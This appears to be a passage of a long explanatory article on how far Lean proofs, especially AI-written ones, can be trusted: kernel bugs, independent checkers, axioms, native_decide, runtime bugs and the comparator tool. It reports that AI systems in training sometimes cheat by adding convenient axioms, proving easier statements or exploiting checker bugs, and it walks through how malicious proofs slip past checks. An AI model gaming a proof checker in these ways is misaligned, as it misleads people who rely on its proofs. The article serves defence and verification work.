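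An up-to-date nanoda rejected the Collatz proof, while lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug. In August, nanoda made the same mistake as the official kernel, and lean4lean probably did not. Someone running current versions of all three would probably have been safe both times. Current versions matter because attackers can use a public bug report about one checker against anyone who has not updated it. The Lean FRO's online comparator now runs nanoda by default and picks up its fixes daily.

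### Paulson's objections

Two days after the fix, Paulson (2026) argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that the affair counted against Lean's whole design. He acknowledged that Isabelle, the proof assistant he created, has had soundness bugs too, but he thinks proof objects are a needless burden because Milner's design protects the logic without storing proofs. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared keeping proof objects for that purpose to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and said that in this case independent checking had failed too.

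De Moura, by contrast, thinks independent checking still works, because the attack needed two distinct bugs in two programs, and one of those bugs already had a fix. The August results partly support him. Nanoda rejected exploits that the official kernel accepted, which Paulson had never seen happen. But people and AI systems found those exploits by looking for bugs in the official kernel, and nanoda's rejection served as confirmation. Paulson's remark still holds if "detected" means that an independent checker was the first to expose a false proof submitted as genuine, since none of these reports describes such a case.

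Paulson's complaint that too much sits in the kernel is harder to answer. Users of set theory and simple type theory construct recursive data types and functions from a few principles. Paulson calls this "honest toil", a phrase from Bertrand Russell, who contrasted it with the theft of postulating what one wants. If someone makes a mistake in such a construction, the kernel rejects the result. Lean builds inductive types, including nested ones, into the kernel itself, so a mistake in how they are implemented, such as the Collatz bug, can make the whole system inconsistent.

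Lean's developers have since moved partway towards Paulson's position. Breitner's tool for rewriting inductive types does the work that Paulson recommends, and it also caught both exploits of the grouping bug. But inductive types remain in the official kernel, and Paulson advises anyone whose main concern is soundness to use HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

Others suggested restricting metaprogramming, since ordinary Lean code could not have reached the Collatz bug. De Moura calls this misguided because the elaborator is untrusted by design, so soundness cannot depend on its refusing to build a bad term. An attacker could also bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly or altering memory. The kernel has to reject bad declarations by itself, in its own process. He is right, and the argument follows from his original case for the kernel. If soundness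 required restricting metaprograms, the code enforcing the restriction would become part of the trusted base.

### Have AI systems exploited Lean without being asked?

De Moura has said that AI systems in training sometimes try to cheat. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, and he called the worry that one would theoretical. He had seen only "publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky.

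The two statements are compatible. A system can cheat without touching the kernel, for instance by adding a convenient axiom or proving an easier statement than the one it was given. Breitner also would not normally see what models try during training, which happens inside AI companies. Still, the public record supports him. Selsam had told his models to look for bugs. De Moura's postmortem mentions only that Kumar had AI assistance, which is not enough to tell whether the model tried the exploit without being told to.

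For now, the documented danger comes from people who direct AI systems at the kernel. This is a serious problem for anyone who accepts proofs from strangers, and a smaller one for a mathematician who asks a model for an honest proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. It argues that AI-written Lean code provides real evidence once someone has run certain tests on it, and that in many cases, including OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet done so systematically. The post disagrees both with readers who took the Lean code as a guarantee and with those who argued that it showed very little because Lean had had a soundness bug and AI systems exploit whatever earns a reward.

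## What else must be trusted when an AI wrote the proof?

Even a kernel with no bugs accepts a false theorem if the proof starts from a false assumption. Lean lets anyone add assumptions with the `axiom` command, and the kernel checks only that the new axiom is a well-formed statement. Someone who receives a proof from an AI system therefore needs to know which axioms the proof uses and whether it proves the theorem they asked for.

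### Axioms

Most mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual, describes them as known to be consistent:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: if a new type groups together objects that stand in some relation, related objects become equal in it, as 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice`: given a proof that a type has at least one object, this axiom supplies one without specifying which.

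Carneiro's set-theoretic model covers all three. The placeholder `sorry`, which users write in place of a missing proof, relies on a fourth axiom, `sorryAx`. This axiom can prove anything, so finished proofs should not depend on it.

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. The list can change even if the proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, from a site written by an AI model, gives a one-line theorem that needed two of Lean's three standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and all three under 4.36.0, because the newer release reached the same library fact by a different route. That change is harmless, but any axiom beyond the standard three needs an explanation.

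A false theorem can take just two lines, as in this version of an example from the manual:

```
axiom oops : False
theorem bad_equation : 2 = 5 := oops.elim
```

The kernel is right to accept this, since 2 = 5 does follow from `False`. The proof is valid and worthless.

Few people would miss an axiom like that, but others look reasonable. Suppose a function f works on lists of any type. In some programming languages, f cannot inspect the type, so it makes no difference whether you apply f to a list before or after changing each element. Someone might add this to Lean as an axiom. But Lean's standard axioms allow a function that empties a list if its elements are natural numbers and otherwise leaves it alone. Take a list with one element that isn't a number, and replace that element with 42. Applying f after the replacement gives an empty list, but applying it before gives a list containing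 42. The axiom implies that these two results are equal, which is a contradiction.

In a thread on the Lean community's chat server (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Jason Rute advised people with AI-generated proofs that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". He could still imagine accepting an axiom for an important earlier result that was too hard to formalise.

### Decide and native_decide

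One tactic adds axioms automatically. The manual's example is the statement that the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. Lean has a test for whether two numbers are equal, and a proof that the test returns true only when they are equal.

The tactic `decide` produces a proof term that is valid only if this test, applied to the sum and to 500,500, computes to true. The kernel checks this by doing the computation itself, so the user doesn't have to trust anything new.

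With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the test to machine code and runs it. If the answer is true, Lean adds an axiom that the test equals true, and the rest of the proof relies on that axiom instead of on arithmetic done by the kernel. This can be much faster, because compiled code does arithmetic directly while the kernel rewrites terms step by step.

Breitner (2026) announced the present form of these axioms in February, in *Heads up*. Before that, the kernel called the compiled code while checking the proof, and every theorem proved this way listed the same general axioms, including one named `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has recorded a separate axiom for each computation. The theorem about the sum would now list something like `bigSum._native.native_decide.ax_1`, and a reader can look up what that axiom asserts. Version 4.35.0 removed the old mechanism.

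Anyone who accepts such an axiom adds the following to the trusted base:

- Lean's compiler.
- The runtime, the low-level code that every compiled Lean program relies on for things like memory.
- Foreign code, since a Lean function can be marked `extern` to run code written in C or another language.
- Replaced implementations, since the label `implemented_by` makes the compiler run a different function from the one in the logic.

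Replaced implementations are the most dangerous of these when the author is untrusted, because Lean doesn't check that the replacement agrees with the original function. An author can define a function that returns false in the logic and have the compiler substitute one that returns true. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, therefore objected that users of the tactic were trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler" as well as the compiler.

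In February 2022, de Moura wrote in *Type theory of lean 4*, a thread that Cheval (2022) began, that he deeply regretted adding the feature behind `native_decide`. He had meant it for users who don't mind a large trusted base with many bugs, but the user he had in mind never used it. He distinguished it from the kernel's use of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers. GMP is heavily tested, has a clear specification and could be swapped for another library, but there was only one Lean compiler, and verifying it was infeasible at the time. His "disaster scenario" was an important theorem proved in Lean only because of a bug in the compiler or runtime.

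He agreed with Carneiro that Mathlib should ban the feature, and Mathlib does. Lean4lean never supported it. Carneiro explained in 2025 that supporting it would have required formalising the compiler's front end and its intermediate language. Under the new design, an external checker just receives another axiom. It can check everything else in the proof, but not whether the axiom is true.

Carneiro wanted users to have different levels of trust for different purposes, and he did not think the feature was a mistake. He thought the tactic suited proofs that depend on huge computations, such as that of the four-colour theorem. In the same discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out that mathematicians already accept proofs that have been checked far less. The proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which concerns sums of three primes, used custom code for numbers below 10^30, and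 perhaps only the people who wrote that code had ever looked at it. Mirek Olšák argued in another Zulip Chat Archive (2025) thread that `native_decide` should eventually become trusted, for instance once somebody verifies the compiler.

These arguments are good for people who wrote the code themselves or know who did, and de Moura had no objection to the feature in software projects without adversarial members. The arguments are much weaker for a proof from an unsupervised AI system, because the system can supply a misleading implementation along with the proof. In October 2026, de Moura still listed verifying parts of the compiler among the work to be done.

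### Two bugs in the runtime

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the false proof to a function that extracts part of a string. The function's logical definition returns the empty string for a request for one byte far past the end of the string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string.

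The false proof evaluates the same expression in both ways. Ordinary evaluation shows that the piece is empty, and `native_decide` shows that it contains the entire text. The two results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any theorem follows from that contradiction.

The kernel worked correctly here, but the axiom it accepted was false. `#print axioms` exposes the trick by listing the `native_decide` axiom after the three standard ones. A user who looked only at the editor would have seen the usual blue check marks.

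Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. It was a small-scale case of de Moura's disaster scenario, involving a theorem nobody doubted. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report, and fixed the remaining disagreement between the two versions five days after it.

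An earlier bug shows that the runtime also matters to people who use Lean to verify software. The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) described an attack on lean-zip, the verified compression library from de Moura's Minnesota talk. A Claude agent ran the library on more than 105 million generated inputs and found one memory error in Lean's runtime but none in the verified code.

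When a program creates an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes to leave room for a header. A 64-bit machine can only count up to 2^64 − 1, and then starts again from 0. A 156-byte archive could list its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes long. The runtime would then add 24, get 23, and reserve 23 bytes for data that could be far longer.

The bug did not make any theorem false, including the one about compression. But that theorem, like con-leche's, describes the source code, while an attacker deals with the compiled program. The agent also found a way to make the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which had no proofs, run out of memory and crash.

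### How to check a proof from a stranger

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. Its authors place AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious group. This is a sensible default, even though most such proofs are probably honest, because the recipient can't tell which ones are. The manual then sets out four checks of increasing strength:

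| Check | What it catches | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | Unfinished proofs, `sorry` in the theorem itself, honest bugs in tactics | `sorry` or a false axiom in something the theorem uses |
| `#print axioms` | `sorry` in any dependency, added axioms, `native_decide` | A metaprogram that records a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
| `lean4checker --fresh`, which puts the stored proofs through the kernel again | Theorems that bypassed the kernel, bugs in Lean's record of what the kernel accepted | Corrupted compiled files, or code that changes the meaning of the statement or takes over the computer |
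| `lake comparator --paranoid` | Changed statements, malicious code, bugs that only some kernels have | A misleading trusted statement, an escape from the sandbox, a bug that all the kernels share |

Each of the first three checks depends on information that the author's code could have altered. Comparator avoids this by starting from a file that the recipient controls. Lean's *Comparator* describes the procedure:

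1. The recipient writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The author submits a solution file with the same statement and a real proof.
2. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what the author's code can do to the rest of the computer.
3. It exports both results as data. None of the author's code runs after this.
4. It compares the two statements, along with every definition they use. This catches an author who keeps the wording of a theorem but redefines one of its terms.
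5. It checks the proof's axioms against a list that the recipient has approved. With only the standard three on the list, the Trail of Bits proof would fail here.
6. It replays the proof through the kernel, or with `--paranoid` through all the kernels that ship with Lean.

The recipient must not compile the solution beforehand, because its code could quietly alter the challenge file.

The need for such a tool was apparent by September 2025, when an AI system called Gauss produced a large Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, observed that people usually checked a proof just by compiling it, printing its axioms and running lean4checker. He thought that SafeVerify, a tool written by a community member, was better than any official tool because it also compared the theorem with a reference copy. The Lean FRO then developed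 comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions.

Comparator can still accept a useless answer to a badly posed question. In an example from its documentation, a challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solver can instead submit the Riemann hypothesis itself, which is trivially equivalent. This passes every check, so somebody has to read the answer to notice that it doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true.

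### Does the statement mean what it should?

Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, proposed four questions for anyone who hears that a proof "is checked in Lean". Artificial Wasteland quotes them in full:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Comparator and the independent kernels largely address the last three questions, although compiling a proof can require powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM.

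No checker can verify that a formal statement matches the intended theorem. Buzzard illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a, b and c may be any natural numbers. It looks right and compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake makes the theorem false, so nobody could prove it. But an AI system asked to prove or disprove the statement could correctly disprove it, and a careless reader might announce that Fermat was wrong. Other mistakes can make a theorem much easier to prove than intended, and the checker will accept the proof without any warning.

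An expert can spot the error in the statement of Fermat's theorem within seconds, but other statements depend on far more code. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture uses more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which lacks some of the necessary definitions. The company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition of one of these groups would probably make the classification false. However, the argument works only for theorems that mathematicians already believe.

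OpenAI's 722 papers show a simpler problem, which is that the Lean code sometimes does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, somewhat fewer than the 325 or so implied by his estimate of 45% of the papers, and the main theorem is missing from the code for about 38 of them, or 13%. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, and OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture.

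Artificial Wasteland found the same kind of gap when it audited its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but 13 of the site's descriptions claimed more than the files proved.

Rute suggested two ways to make statements easier to trust. A reader can trace each definition back to others that many people already use. An author can also prove small test theorems that show what a new definition means, as mathematicians did in an earlier project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment. An AI system can write these proofs, because a person only needs to read the theorem statements.

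### A bet on whether anyone would notice

After the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a formal-methods researcher and a Lean metaprogrammer bet $256, payable to charity, on whether a flawed AI-written proof would fool experts within a year. The proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time discussing it on the community's chat server. The researcher wins if the programmers need at least 48 hours to find the flaw, which may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

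The researcher expects AI companies to train models heavily on Lean because it can grade proofs automatically, and he says reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. He also points to computer security, where attackers have found routes nobody had thought to defend, including some that exploit the physics of memory chips.

The metaprogrammer agrees that more bugs will turn up and that some model will exploit one, but he is betting that the community would catch it quickly. An exploit that gets past the kernels also has to look normal in every other Lean tool, and most exploits are brittle. For example, writing out the Collatz proof's bad declaration as ordinary Lean code would have exposed it. Suspicious metaprograms also have to call a small number of recognisable functions. Since comparator works from exported data, investigators can examine a suspect proof without running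 its author's code. He worries most about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof, because AI systems can easily write 100 million lines.

His reasons are strong for bugs in Lean but weak for a wrong theorem statement, as he partly concedes. Nothing malfunctions when the statement is wrong, so a tool that looks for strange behaviour would find nothing. Experts would probably catch a mistake in a short statement within two days, because they would read it first. The researcher would have the best chance of getting a wrong statement past them with a theorem like the classification of finite simple groups, where reading the statement means reading thousands of lines of new definitions.
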